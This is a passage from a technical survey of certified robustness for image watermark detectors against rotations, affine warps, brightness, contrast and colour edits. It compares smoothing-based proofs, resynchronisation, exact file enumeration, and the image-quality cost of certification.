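A rotation too small to notice can change an image far more than the smoothed decoders' pixel certificates cover. Rotating a 128 × 128 image by one degree about its centre moves a pixel at a typical distance of 52 pixels from the centre by about 0.9 pixels. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05, each value changes by roughly 0.045, and the image changes by 0.045 × √49,152 ≈ 10 in ℓ2 norm. At σ = 0.1, the sampling ceiling on the certified radius is 0.32, which would cover a rotation of only about 0.03 degrees.

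Running more noisy copies cannot close this gap, because no ℓ2 certificate can have a radius larger than the watermark's ℓ2 norm, which is about 2.2 at 40 dB.

### Random angles instead of random pixels

A rotation can be described by a single number, its angle, so Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, added noise to the angle instead of the pixel values. Their smoothed classifier rotates many copies of the image by random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote.

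If an attacker first rotates the picture by γ, each copy is rotated by γ plus a random angle. This moves the centre of the distribution of total angles from 0 to γ without changing its shape, so the argument about overlapping noise clouds works for angles as it does for pixels. The certified angle is again σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of copies that give the majority answer.

With σ = 2 degrees and p = 99%, the certified angle is 4.7 degrees. The formula does not include the number of pixels. The noise is also smaller than the change it protects against, which is not true of pixel noise.

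The argument's one assumption is that rotating by γ and then by β gives the same picture as rotating once by γ + β. This holds exactly for rotations of a plane but only approximately for rotations of a pixel grid.

### W-CR: six numbers for a warp

In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues applied this kind of smoothing to watermarks. Their method, W-CR, is the certified part of a larger system, W-IR, which also tries to limit how much a marked picture reveals about its watermark.

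W-CR's yes-or-no detector takes a majority vote over altered copies of the picture, and a copy passes if its bitwise accuracy is at least τ. One version makes these copies by adding Gaussian noise to the pixel values. It gives the same result as the regression decoder of Jiang and colleagues, because the median accuracy reaches τ when at least half of the copies pass.

The other version warps the picture's coordinates. It moves the point (x, y) to

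(x + β₁x + β₂y + β₃, y + β₄x + β₅y + β₆).

These six numbers can describe any affine transformation, meaning any combination of rotation, resizing, shifting and slanting. W-CR draws each of them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It measures an attacker's warp by the square root of the sum of the six squares, and the certified radius is again σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The theorem comes from Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*. (W-CR's printed formula omits the leading x and y. Without them, six numbers near zero would shrink the whole picture almost to a point, so the formula above follows DeformRS.)

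Zhang and colleagues tested two watermarks, HiDDeN and StegaStamp. StegaStamp is a 2020 system designed to hide links in printed photographs. They trained each watermark on everyday scenes from COCO and faces from CelebA-HQ, at 128 × 128 pixels and with 100-bit messages. After 500 rounds of training without noise, they trained each model for another 100 or 200 rounds with the noise used in smoothing. The noise levels were σ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for pixel values and σ = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for the six warp parameters. They then certified 500 test images from each dataset, using N = 100,000 altered copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%.

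Certified accuracy, the share of marked images that the detector both recognised and certified, averaged 99.57% for pixel noise and 98.77% for warps. Each average covers 12 combinations of watermark, collection and noise level, and all the failures came from StegaStamp on COCO. For warps, that pair scored 94.6%, 94.8% and 95.8% as the noise increased, and the other nine combinations scored 100%. These models lacked W-IR's extra training against leakage. With that training, the individual results averaged 99.5% for both kinds of change.

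### What a perfect score depends on

Zhang and colleagues report the two averages without a radius or a value for τ. The certification procedure gives an image a radius once it establishes, with sufficient confidence, that more than half of the altered copies pass, so the averages probably count every image with a radius above zero. Results at larger radii appear only as curves, in which certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius. The sampling ceiling would produce such a drop when nearly every copy passes.

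The missing threshold matters most for HiDDeN. Its bitwise accuracy on unaltered marked images was 80% to 90% when trained with warps and 75% to 87% when trained with pixel noise. It still scored 100% in every certification test, including those at larger radii, while StegaStamp sometimes failed these tests despite decoding at least 99.9% of its bits correctly. A low threshold could explain HiDDeN's result. In one setting, its accuracy averaged 74.6% and every unaltered image still passed, so the threshold τ could not have been above 0.74 there.

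The table's second column assumes that an unmarked image's bits behave like fair coin flips. The third assumes that each bit of a marked image is right 80% of the time under noise, independently of the others.

| Matches required out of 100 | False positive rate | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8% | 3.8σ, the sampling ceiling |
| 65 | 0.18% | 3.6σ |
| 70 | 0.004% | 2.5σ |
| 74 | 0.00008% | 1.6σ |

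Under these assumptions, HiDDeN could reach the ceiling only with a threshold near 60 matches, at which the decoder would wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 35. HiDDeN's errors may be more regular than independent errors, which would allow a higher threshold. The smoothed detector may also raise fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because most warped copies of an unmarked image would have to pass the threshold for it to be flagged. But certified accuracy counts only marked images, so a detector that accepted everything would score 100%. StegaStamp's slightly lower scores are better evidence of robustness, since a decoder that reads nearly every bit correctly can use a strict threshold.

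### From a radius to degrees and pixels

With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, no certified radius can exceed 3.81σ. Converting this to an angle requires knowing the coordinate unit, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. Alfarra and colleagues scale both axes from −1 to 1, and W-CR presumably does the same. If so, one unit is 64 pixels in a 128 × 128 image.

A rotation by θ about the centre sets β₁ and β₅ to cos θ − 1, β₂ to −sin θ and β₄ to sin θ. The sum of the squares is 4 − 4 cos θ, so the size of the warp is

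2√2 · sin(θ/2).

Resizing by a factor s has size √2 · |s − 1|, and the size of a shift is its length in these units. The largest change of each kind that W-CR can certify on its own is therefore:

| Noise σ | Largest radius | Rotation | Resizing | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 1.5° | 2.7% | 2.4 pixels |
| 0.02 | 0.076 | 3.1° | 5.4% | 4.9 pixels |
| 0.03 | 0.114 | 4.6° | 8.1% | 7.3 pixels |

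When an edit combines rotation, scaling and shifting, its total size must be within the certified radius. Rotating by 2 degrees, resizing by 3% and shifting by 2 pixels give a total size of 0.073, which is just within the radius at σ = 0.02. Cropping away a quarter of the width and height and enlarging the rest gives a size of about 0.35, three times the largest certified radius.

These limits assume that essentially every warped copy passes. If HiDDeN had to match 74 bits and got each right 80% of the time, its certified angle at σ = 0.03 would be about 1.9 degrees instead of 4.6.

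These guarantees still cover far larger rotations than a pixel certificate could, but they are small compared with ordinary editing. Even 4.6 degrees is just short of 5 degrees, the smallest fixed rotation in the test list of *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*. Certifying 10 degrees would require a σ of at least 0.065. Zhang and colleagues report that training had trouble converging with stronger warps, though they suggest that the original training recipes for HiDDeN and StegaStamp may be the cause.

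Smoothing over fewer parameters might certify larger distortions, because the decoder would face a narrower range of them. Alfarra and colleagues also smoothed over the angle alone, drawing angles uniformly between −λ and λ. With two possible answers, the certified angle is then λ(2p − 1). On handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they certified at least 80% of test images against rotations of up to 100 degrees. These results are for image classifiers, whose task tolerates more distortion than reading a faint signal does.

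A provider can check whole-pixel shifts without smoothing by trying every one of them. Covering up to 7 pixels in each direction takes 15 × 15 = 225 runs of the decoder instead of 100,000, and the result has no failure probability. Shifts by fractions of a pixel would need another method.

### A saved picture is resampled twice

W-CR's theorem assumes that an attack changes only the six numbers that define the warp. Each copy is then the original marked picture, warped once by the sum of the attacker's numbers and the random ones. In practice, an attacker warps the picture and saves it, so the detector has to warp the saved file again.

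A rotated pixel grid rarely lines up with the old one, so software estimates each new value from nearby old ones, usually by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Doing this twice can destroy detail that a single warp would keep. For example, if a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes is shifted sideways by half a pixel, every new value is the average of a black and a white pixel, so the picture turns a uniform grey. Shifting it back leaves it grey, but the theorem treats the two shifts as a total shift of zero, which would return the original stripes. A watermark made of fine patterns could disappear in the same way.

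A second mismatch between the theorem and practice occurs at the image borders. If an attacker shifts a 128 × 128 image 7 pixels to the left and saves it, the file loses the leftmost 7 columns, about 5% of the image. When one of the detector's random warps moves the image back to the right, that strip stays empty, whereas in the theorem its pixels return.

Resizing adds a smaller error. If the attacker changes the scale by 8%, the detector's random warps become 8% larger or smaller relative to the original picture. The two noise distributions then differ in spread as well as position, so the formula for R needs a correction. Rotations and shifts don't need this correction, because rotating noise that spreads equally in all directions leaves its distribution unchanged.

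The theorem of Alfarra and colleagues still holds for the attacker they consider, who controls the parameters of a transformation for a given input, as when someone changes the pose of a face in a simulator. The simulator produces each picture once, from a complete scene. They call the methods of Fischer and colleagues "not directly comparable" with theirs because those methods assume a different attacker. A person removing a watermark has only the finished file, so W-CR's warp certificate does not cover the attack that matters most for watermarks.

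The certificate may still be a fair guide to what the detector withstands. Zhang and colleagues made 100 test pictures by combining pixel changes with warps. Every W-CR model recognised all of them, while a StegaStamp model with ordinary robustness training recognised 10% and one without it recognised none. They label these results "certified accuracy", but the results are only empirical, because each of their theorems covers either pixel changes or warps, never both together.

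Fischer and colleagues ran a similar check on image classifiers. They smoothed the classifier over rotation angles, ignored interpolation, and attacked each picture with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 26% for the ordinary classifier and 85% for the smoothed one. They call this version a heuristic defence because the theorem's conditions do not hold.

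### Two proofs that account for resampling

To obtain a proof, Fischer and colleagues measure the interpolation error, which is the difference between rotating an image twice and rotating it once by the total angle. If the ℓ2 norm of this error is at most E, a classifier whose answer is unaffected by pixel changes of that size will give the same answer in both cases. They therefore smooth twice, adding pixel noise inside the vote over angles. The inner smoothing protects against the interpolation error, and the outer smoothing handles the rotation. Where the bound E holds only for most random angles, they subtract the share of angles that exceed it from p.

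This error is large by the standards of watermark certificates. E was 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 0.95 to 1.35 for ImageNet, even after each picture was darkened at the edges to hide the missing borders and blurred to remove fine detail. W-CR's pixel noise could in principle absorb errors of this size, since its ceiling is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The blurring is a bigger obstacle, because it could remove a fine watermark along with the error.

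Fischer and colleagues also show why certifying the received file can mislead. Suppose someone rotates a picture by 10 degrees, and a proof shows that the answer for the rotated file stays the same under any rotation of up to 10 degrees. Rotating the file back does not restore the original, so the proof does not cover the original. Their strictest method therefore computes a set containing every picture that could have produced the received file. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, it certified 81% of attacked images. A watermark provider can usually avoid this difficulty by certifying its own marked picture before release.

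Li, Weber and colleagues, in *TSS* (2021), found a way to do this without rotating anything at detection time. Their smoothed classifier adds only pixel noise, and the proof for rotation has three steps:

1. Rotate the original by many closely spaced angles and compute an ordinary ℓ2 certificate for each rotated picture.
2. Find an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest tested one. Between the tested angles, they measure the distance at a finer set of angles and use a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can grow in the remaining gaps.
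3. If every certificate from the first step has a radius above M, the answer is the same for the whole range of angles.

Every rotated picture already includes the attacker's interpolation, and the detector does not interpolate again. The method blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so that rotation neither adds nor removes content. This discards about 21% of a square image, and a watermark would have to survive in the rest.

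Li and colleagues can also certify a rotation, a brightness change and a small ℓ2 change together, which covers an attacker whose rotation is slightly inexact. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of test images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 26.6% when they added a brightness change of up to 20% and an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05.

The table compares how the three approaches treat a rotated file. Its last column gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against rotations of up to 10 degrees.

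| Method | Interpolation | Lost borders | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | Counted once | Assumed to remain available | 91.8% |
| Fischer and colleagues | Error bounded and absorbed by pixel noise | Edges darkened | 37% |
| Li and colleagues, TSS | Included in each tested picture | Blacked out beyond a circle | 70.6% |

The percentages reflect differences in the classifiers and their training as well as in the proofs. Still, the method with the highest percentage assumes the weakest attacker, and W-CR's scores for warps depend on the same assumption.

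TSS seems the best suited of the three to watermarks, because it can use the smoothed decoders of Jiang and colleagues without changing their proof. A one-degree rotation changes a 128 × 128 picture by about 10, so a radius of 0.32 covers about 0.03 degrees on either side of each tested angle. Covering rotations of up to 5 degrees in both directions would take roughly 150 tested angles. With 10,000 noisy copies per angle, the provider would run the decoder about 1.5 million times per picture, although Li and colleagues reduce such counts by stopping as soon as a result is clear. Saving the rotated picture with 8-bit values typically adds a change of 0.25, which would use up most of the radius. A practical version would therefore need stronger pixel noise and a decoder that can read rotated pictures through it.

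Both proofs rely on special properties of the transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) points out that they cover simple cases such as rotation and shifting, but not most complex edits.

### Finding the rotation and undoing it

A detector can also estimate how someone has transformed an image, reverse the change and then read the watermark. This method, called resynchronisation, can handle much larger changes than W-CR certifies, including mirroring.

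*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark that geometric edits destroy almost completely. It applies to generators that build a picture from tokens, each roughly representing a small patch. The generator favours a secret subset of tokens, and the detector converts the picture back into tokens and counts how many belong to that subset. With one such generator, 66% of the tokens came back unchanged from an unedited picture, but only 2% did after a 10-degree rotation and 1% after a mirror flip.

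A second watermark helps recover the tokens by carrying a different 32-bit message in each quarter of the picture. The detector reads these messages across the image, tries a grid of rotation angles, and for each angle looks for the two perpendicular lines that best separate the four messages. The position of the lines and the arrangement of the messages reveal rotations, flips and crops. In one example, flipping the image raised the probability of getting such a token count by chance to 0.66, and undoing the flip lowered it to 5 × 10⁻³⁸.

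The table shows the share of watermarked images detected at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over several edits of each kind. The pixel edits include blur, noise, compression and brightness changes.

| Generator | Geometric edits, without → with resynchronisation | Pixel edits, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Taming | 1% → 82% | 92% → 83% |
| Chameleon | 2% → 64% | 89% → 76% |
| RAR-XL | 3% → 82% | 98% → 89% |

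Detection after pixel edits fell because moderate edits sometimes garble the four messages. The detector then reverses a transformation that never happened, which scrambles the tokens. Strong edits often erase the messages entirely, and then the detector doesn't try to reverse anything. The four-quarter pattern also works only for crops that keep one corner of the original.

Trying many rotations and keeping the best score is simpler, but it causes more false positives. If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.01% per angle and tries 360 angles, its overall rate could be as high as 3.6%. The provider would need a stricter threshold to compensate. Jovanović and colleagues avoid most of these extra false positives by using the second watermark to choose the correction before they test the first.

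Fernandez, Souček and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking*, trained a system called SyncSeal for the same task. One network adds an invisible signal to the picture, and another predicts the parameters of the transformation from the edited picture. They trained the two together to minimise the prediction error. A provider can add SyncSeal on top of an existing watermark, and in their experiments this let watermarks survive geometric edits that had previously made them undetectable.

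The evidence for both systems is experimental, and neither has a robustness certificate. An attacker can target the synchronisation signal instead of the watermark, and a small pixel change might produce a wrong estimate. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails against an attack that first disrupts this signal and then transforms the image, and they expect the same attack to break most other current watermarks.

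A decoder that uses resynchronisation can still be certified. The proof in TSS uses only a decoder's outputs, so it would also work for a decoder that first estimates and reverses the rotation. The decoder would have to find the angle reliably under pixel noise, and the provider would have to test the whole range of angles. Mirror flips and quarter turns of a square image would be much easier to add. They move pixels without interpolation and without cutting off the borders, so each needs only one more pixel certificate.

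## Certifying against brightness, contrast and colour changes

Raising every value of a 128 × 128 colour image by one 8-bit level is invisible, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.87, already beyond the smoothed decoders' sampling ceiling of 0.32. Raising every value by three levels exceeds the limit of about 2.2 on any ℓ2 certificate for a mark embedded at 40 dB. Brightening by a tenth of the full range has a norm of 22.

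A brightness change, like a rotation, has only one parameter, so a detector can add its random noise to that parameter instead of to the pixels.

### Smoothing over brightness and contrast

In TSS, Li and colleagues describe a brightness and contrast edit by two numbers. It adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies the result by e^k:

x → e^k · (x + b).

A positive k raises the contrast and a negative k lowers it. The proof needs two edits in a row to amount to a single edit of the same kind, and here they do. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

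e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂).

The detector edits many copies of the picture, drawing k and b for each from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_k and σ_b, and takes a majority vote. If the attacker changes only the brightness, the earlier argument about overlapping noise clouds still applies, and the certified shift is σ_b · Φ⁻¹(p). A detector that varied only the contrast would certify any |k| below σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ_b = 0.1 and 10,000 copies, the largest certifiable brightness shift is again 0.32, but here that means shifting every pixel value by 82 grey levels, a change with an ℓ2 length of 71.

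When the detector varies both, any contrast change by the attacker complicates the proof, even if the brightness stays the same. It rescales the brightness noise that the detector adds afterwards, so the two clouds differ in spread as well as position. Resizing causes the same problem for warps. Li and colleagues correct for it in two steps:

1. They find p′, the lowest share of votes the majority answer could have if only the spread changed. When the contrast falls, the brightness noise becomes wider relative to the original picture, and the worst classifier is right only near the centre of the cloud. This gives p′ = 2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1. When the contrast rises, the worst classifier is right only in the tails, which gives p′ = 2 − 2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)).
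2. They then treat the rest as an ordinary shift. The answer cannot change if √((k/σ_k)² + (b · e^k/σ_b)²) is less than Φ⁻¹(p′).

For example, suppose σ_k and σ_b are both 0.2, and the provider wants to cover every contrast factor from 0.83 to 1.2 combined with every shift of up to 0.1. About 92% of the edited copies must then give the right answer.

For image classifiers, the results are much better here than for rotation. The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary classifier under the stronger of two attacks with the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier, which uses 100,000 copies of each picture.

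| Test images | Edit | Ordinary, under attack | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness, up to 40% | 42.6% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast, each up to 40% | 9.6% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet | Brightness, up to 40% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | Brightness and contrast, each up to 40% | 0.0% | 61.4% |

On unedited ImageNet pictures, the ordinary classifier was right 74.4% of the time and the smoothed one 72.2%, so smoothing over brightness reduced accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues also certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures against a combination of blur, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%.

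### Gamma, hue and saturation

Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power γ, which leaves black and white unchanged but alters the tones between them. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, so their values of log γ add. Normal noise on log γ would therefore certify any correction with |log γ| below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) certify gamma changes with a more general method. They bound how fast the smoothed classifier's confidence can fall as the parameter changes, then add up this bound along a path from the unedited picture to the edited one. Where no formula exists, they estimate the worst case from samples, and a strict proof would need to allow for the error in that estimate. On ImageNet they certified 66% of pictures for γ between 1 and 2, compared with 50% for an earlier method. The gain was small for brightness,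 the simplest edit, where they report 69% for changes of up to 0.4, compared with 68% for TSS and 67% for *GSmooth*.

Hue and saturation changes mix the three colour channels. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, certify robustness to these changes without smoothing. They write the edit as extra network layers in front of the classifier. The enlarged network takes the size of the edit as its input, so existing verification programs can bound its output over a range of sizes. This works for hue because red, green and blue each rise and fall in straight lines as a colour moves around the colour wheel, and standard network units can reproduce such lines exactly. Changing saturation scales each channel's distance from the pixel's lightness.

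A verifier that covers a whole range of edits in one pass must also cover every blend of the edited pictures, including blends that no edit in the range would produce. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore split the range into small intervals and certify each one separately. The table gives average results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The second column converts each edit into a limit on pixel changes, and the last shows the smallest edit that fooled the network in a grid search.

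| Edit | Certified through pixel limits | Certified with edit layers and splitting | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.4° | 108° | 118° |
| Saturation | 0.003 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

The certified limits are close to those found by attacks, so better proofs could raise them only a little for this network. But the network is small, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers tested were right on only 60% to 70% of test images. A watermark decoder is probably too large for this method. One layer with 64 channels at 128 × 128 pixels has about a million activations, ten times the size at which Cohen and colleagues found that exact verification stopped scaling. Verifiers that use approximate bounds, like the ones used here, can handle larger networks, but their bounds loosen as networks grow.

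Smoothing could certify a large decoder against hue shifts. A hue shift turns every colour by the same angle and leaves its saturation and lightness unchanged, so successive shifts add up and never produce an invalid colour. The certified angle would be σ · Φ⁻¹(p), as for rotation. Saturation scalings also compose, but only until some colour reaches full saturation.

For edits that don't compose, *GSmooth* trains a second network to imitate the edit and proves a bound for the imitation. The proof applies to the real edit only as far as the imitation is accurate. Watermarks need a close imitation, because an error of 1% in each pixel value would be as large as a mark embedded at 40 dB.

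### Moving the proof to a saved file

None of these experiments involved a watermark, but the vote is easy to adapt to watermark detection, as W-CR's vote over warped copies shows. The provider would have to train the decoder on pictures with the same random brightness and contrast changes, and measure how often the new detector flags unmarked pictures.

Clipping is a bigger obstacle. The TSS formula lets pixel values go above white or below black, but an image file can't store values outside that range. If an attacker brightens a picture by 0.3, a value of 0.9 becomes 1.0 instead of 1.2. When the detector darkens one of its copies by 0.3, that value becomes 0.7, while the theorem assumes that it returns to 0.9. The detector can avoid clipping its own copies, but it can't recover the values that were clipped in the attacker's file. Adding pixel noise to the vote would absorb only a tiny loss,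 because an ℓ2 allowance of 0.25 is used up when 25 of the 49,152 values each lose 0.05.

Rounding also destroys information. After a gamma correction with γ = 2, the 12 darkest of the 256 levels all round to black, and no later correction can separate them.

But rounding also makes an exact check possible, because an 8-bit picture saved again with 8 bits can take only finitely many forms. Adding 10.3 levels to whole-number values and rounding gives the same file as adding 10. All brightness shifts of up to 20% of the range therefore produce only 103 different files, and a provider can run the decoder on every one. This check includes clipping and rounding, needs no smoothing and has no failure probability. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that testing a grid of settings proves nothing about continuous edits, because a harmful setting could lie between two harmless ones. That is true for pictures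 with unlimited precision, but here every setting in between gives one of the 103 files already tested.

Contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2 give at most about 12,000 different files, and gamma corrections from 0.5 to 2 give at most about 21,700, because the output for each of the 256 pixel levels changes only at certain settings. These counts are comparable to the number of copies a smoothed decoder uses. Checking every file becomes impractical when brightness and contrast vary together, because there are then tens of millions of possible files. It also works only if the attacker saves a plain 8-bit file, without JPEG compression or added noise.

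### Marks that a brightness change leaves alone

A watermark can also be designed so that its detector hardly responds to brightness. With a linear correlation detector, adding b to every pixel changes the score by b times the sum of the detector's weights. If the weights sum to zero, brightening the image doesn't change the score until pixel values clip. Lowering the contrast still reduces the score because it weakens the watermark along with the rest of the image.

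The watermark certificates based on smoothing, from Jiang and colleagues and W-CR, cover only pixel changes and affine warps. A different kind of watermark does come with a guarantee for tonal edits. Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Spread them Apart*, give each user a secret list of pixel pairs. Each pair carries one bit, which is 0 if the first pixel is at least as bright as the second and 1 if it is darker. The generator adjusts its compressed representation of the picture, in up to 700 optimisation steps, until the pairs have the right order and differ by a chosen margin, set to 0.2 in the experiments. (The printed training loss has the wrong sign and would push the pairs into the wrong order, but the guarantee depends only on the finished picture.)

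Pautov and colleagues state guarantees for bounded additive changes, multiplication and exponentiation. For additive changes, they sort the pixel pairs by half the difference in brightness within each pair. Fewer than k bits can flip if every pixel changes by less than the k-th smallest of these half-differences. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a minimum difference of 0.2 within each pair therefore protects every bit against any change of less than 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 grey levels in an 8-bit image.

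Tonal edits are easier to resist. Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number or raising to a positive power never changes which of two values is larger, and neither does any other tone curve that always rises. A watermark that depends only on such comparisons therefore has, in principle, an unlimited certified range for brightness, contrast and gamma.

In a saved file, ties limit the guarantee. When both pixels of a pair reach pure white, the decoder reads a 0, so every 1 among the clipped pairs is lost. A picture brightened to solid white decodes to all zeros, which matches about half of a random watermark. If the two values differ by a margin of at least 0.2 (51 levels), the darker one is at most 0.8, so brightening by up to 50 levels cannot turn both white. Likewise, darkening by up to 50 levels cannot turn both black. Rounding causes no ties as long as the two values remain at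 least one level apart, so the same margin would survive a 50-fold reduction in contrast.

This protection doesn't cover every colour edit. If both values of a pair come from the same colour channel, the bit survives edits that apply a separate tone curve to each channel, such as a white-balance correction. Hue and saturation changes can reverse the order of the two values because they mix the channels. Brightening only part of the picture can also reverse it.

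### A uniform shift of Luminark's pattern

Luminark's detector compares patches with fixed cutoffs instead of with each other, so brightness changes affect it. Xu and colleagues' detection rule makes it possible to calculate that effect exactly, as with pixel changes.

Brightening a picture by b raises the brightness of every patch by b. Patches with a plus sign that already match will still match, and some unmatched ones may begin to match. Only patches with a minus sign that lie within b of their cutoffs can stop matching. Darkening can break matches only in plus patches.

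Suppose 61 of the 64 patches match, 30 of them with minus signs, and detection requires 42. To prevent detection, brightening must flip 20 of those 30. If their distances from the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, this takes a shift of about 0.065, or 16 grey levels. An attacker who could darken some patches and brighten others would need only about 8 levels, because they could flip any of the 61 matching patches.

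This bound still holds after clipping, which can only make a patch move by less than b. Rounding moves a patch average by at most half a level, so the provider can account for it by subtracting half a level from each distance.

Combined changes to contrast and brightness can also be certified, apart from clipping. A patch of brightness L reaches its cutoff t exactly when L + b = e^(−k) · t. On a chart with b on one axis and e^(−k) on the other, this equation is a straight line. The 64 lines divide the chart into at most 2,081 regions, and the number of matches is the same throughout each region. The provider can count the matches once per region and certify a range of edits without running a network. For gamma, every patch's brightness falls steadily as γ rises, so each patch crosses its cutoff at most once.

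Hue changes are more dangerous because a large shift can push a strongly coloured patch across any brightness cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, pure yellow and pure blue are opposite each other on the colour wheel and have the same lightness, but Luminark's formula gives yellow a brightness of 0.886 and blue 0.114.

### Tested resistance to colour edits

Most of the evidence on colour edits comes from tests, which do not certify robustness. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared nine watermarks in *CLaW*, using pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and brightened by a factor of 1.5. Seven place a pattern in the generator's starting noise. RivaGAN marks the finished picture, and CLaW, their own method, adds its mark during the last steps of generation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked pictures found with the share of flagged pictures that are marked.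 A score of 1 means no errors.

| Watermark | Unedited | Brightened by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| GaussMarker | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| SERUM | not given | 0.9965 |
| WIND | 0.9901 | 0.9877 |
| RingID | 0.9935 | 0.9712 |
| SFW | 0.9848 | 0.9637 |
| CLaW | 1.0000 | 0.9616 |
| RivaGAN | 0.9914 | 0.9496 |
| PRC | 0.9712 | 0.9224 |

Their scores imply that CLaW missed about 7% of marked pictures and PRC about 14%, assuming neither raised false alarms. CLaW scored above 0.99 on the other seven edits tested, so brightening was its hardest, even though Song and colleagues had trained its decoder with random colour changes. Clipping may be part of the reason brightening was harder, because multiplying pixel values by 1.5 turns all those above 170 white, which erases any mark in the brightest third of the range.

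Combining edits did more damage. When Song and colleagues brightened images, drew random strokes over them and compressed them as JPEGs, in one round or three, CLaW's average score fell to 0.83 and RivaGAN's to 0.51, while Gaussian Shading still scored 1.00.

The brightness test used a single strength in one direction, and none of the eight edits changed hue, saturation or contrast on its own. Luminark's test varied all of these, but only by up to 10% and at random settings. An attacker who can query the detector could search for the worst setting instead.

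## What certification costs: image quality, computation and easier forgery

W-CR certified nearly all its test images, but its encoders changed the pictures much more than encoders trained without noise did. Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed for detection. In the W-CR experiments, training a watermark to survive noise made it easier to copy onto other pictures.

### Why a larger radius needs a stronger mark

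With 100,000 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed 3.81σ. A larger radius therefore needs stronger noise, and the decoder still has to find the mark in the noisy copies. Stronger noise alone is not enough. With the linear detector, for example, the picture's distance to the decision boundary does not depend on σ, and only a longer mark increases it.

A detector that resists both removal and forgery up to a radius R needs a mark with an ℓ2 length of at least 2R, since the certified regions around the marked and unmarked images cannot overlap. For an image with d pixel values, the length of the mark is √d · 10^(−PSNR/20), so it doubles with each 6 dB drop in PSNR. At σ = 0.5, W-CR can certify a radius of at most 1.9. Certifying that radius against both removal and forgery on a 128 × 128 image requires a mark with a length of at least 3.8, which limits PSNR to 35 dB.

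The marks in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* were much stronger than that. The table gives their PSNR in decibels.

| Watermark and images | No noise training | Pixel noise, σ = 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.5 | Warps, σ = 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, COCO | 30.79 | 27.22 / 23.97 / 19.92 | 28.24 / 27.18 / 26.03 |
| StegaStamp, CelebA-HQ | 31.39 | 30.01 / 25.60 / 19.48 | 33.33 / 32.89 / 30.57 |
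| HiDDeN, COCO | 32.84 | 27.66 / 24.09 / 21.76 | 29.65 / 29.59 / 29.59 |
| HiDDeN, CelebA-HQ | 35.51 | 26.24 / 22.52 / 20.85 | 32.08 / 31.67 / 32.10 |

For StegaStamp on COCO, the typical change per pixel value rose from 7 grey levels without noise training to 11, 16 and 26 with training at the three noise levels. The length of the mark rose from 6.4 to 22.4.

Training on warps reduced image quality much less than training on pixel noise. PSNR averaged 30.2 dB with warps, 24.1 dB with pixel noise and 32.6 dB with neither. A small warp moves the mark without weakening it much, whereas pixel noise can obscure it. StegaStamp's marks on faces even became fainter after training with the two milder warps, perhaps because the models were trained for 100 extra rounds.

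Smoothing affects image classifiers differently, by making them less accurate on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier on such pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1, because a classifier cannot change the picture to compensate for the noise. A watermark encoder can do so by strengthening the mark. After noise training, W-CR therefore still recognised 99.97% of unaltered marked pictures on average, but image quality fell.

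Some of this loss is probably avoidable. Suppose each of 100 bits had its own pattern, at right angles to the others, and the picture did not interfere. At σ = 0.5, patterns of length 0.64 would let a decoder read each bit correctly in 90% of noisy copies. Nearly every copy would then match at least 74 bits, enough to reach the sampling ceiling. The whole mark would have length 6.4, or 31 dB. W-CR's mark was 3.5 times as long. This estimate is optimistic because real pictures do interfere.

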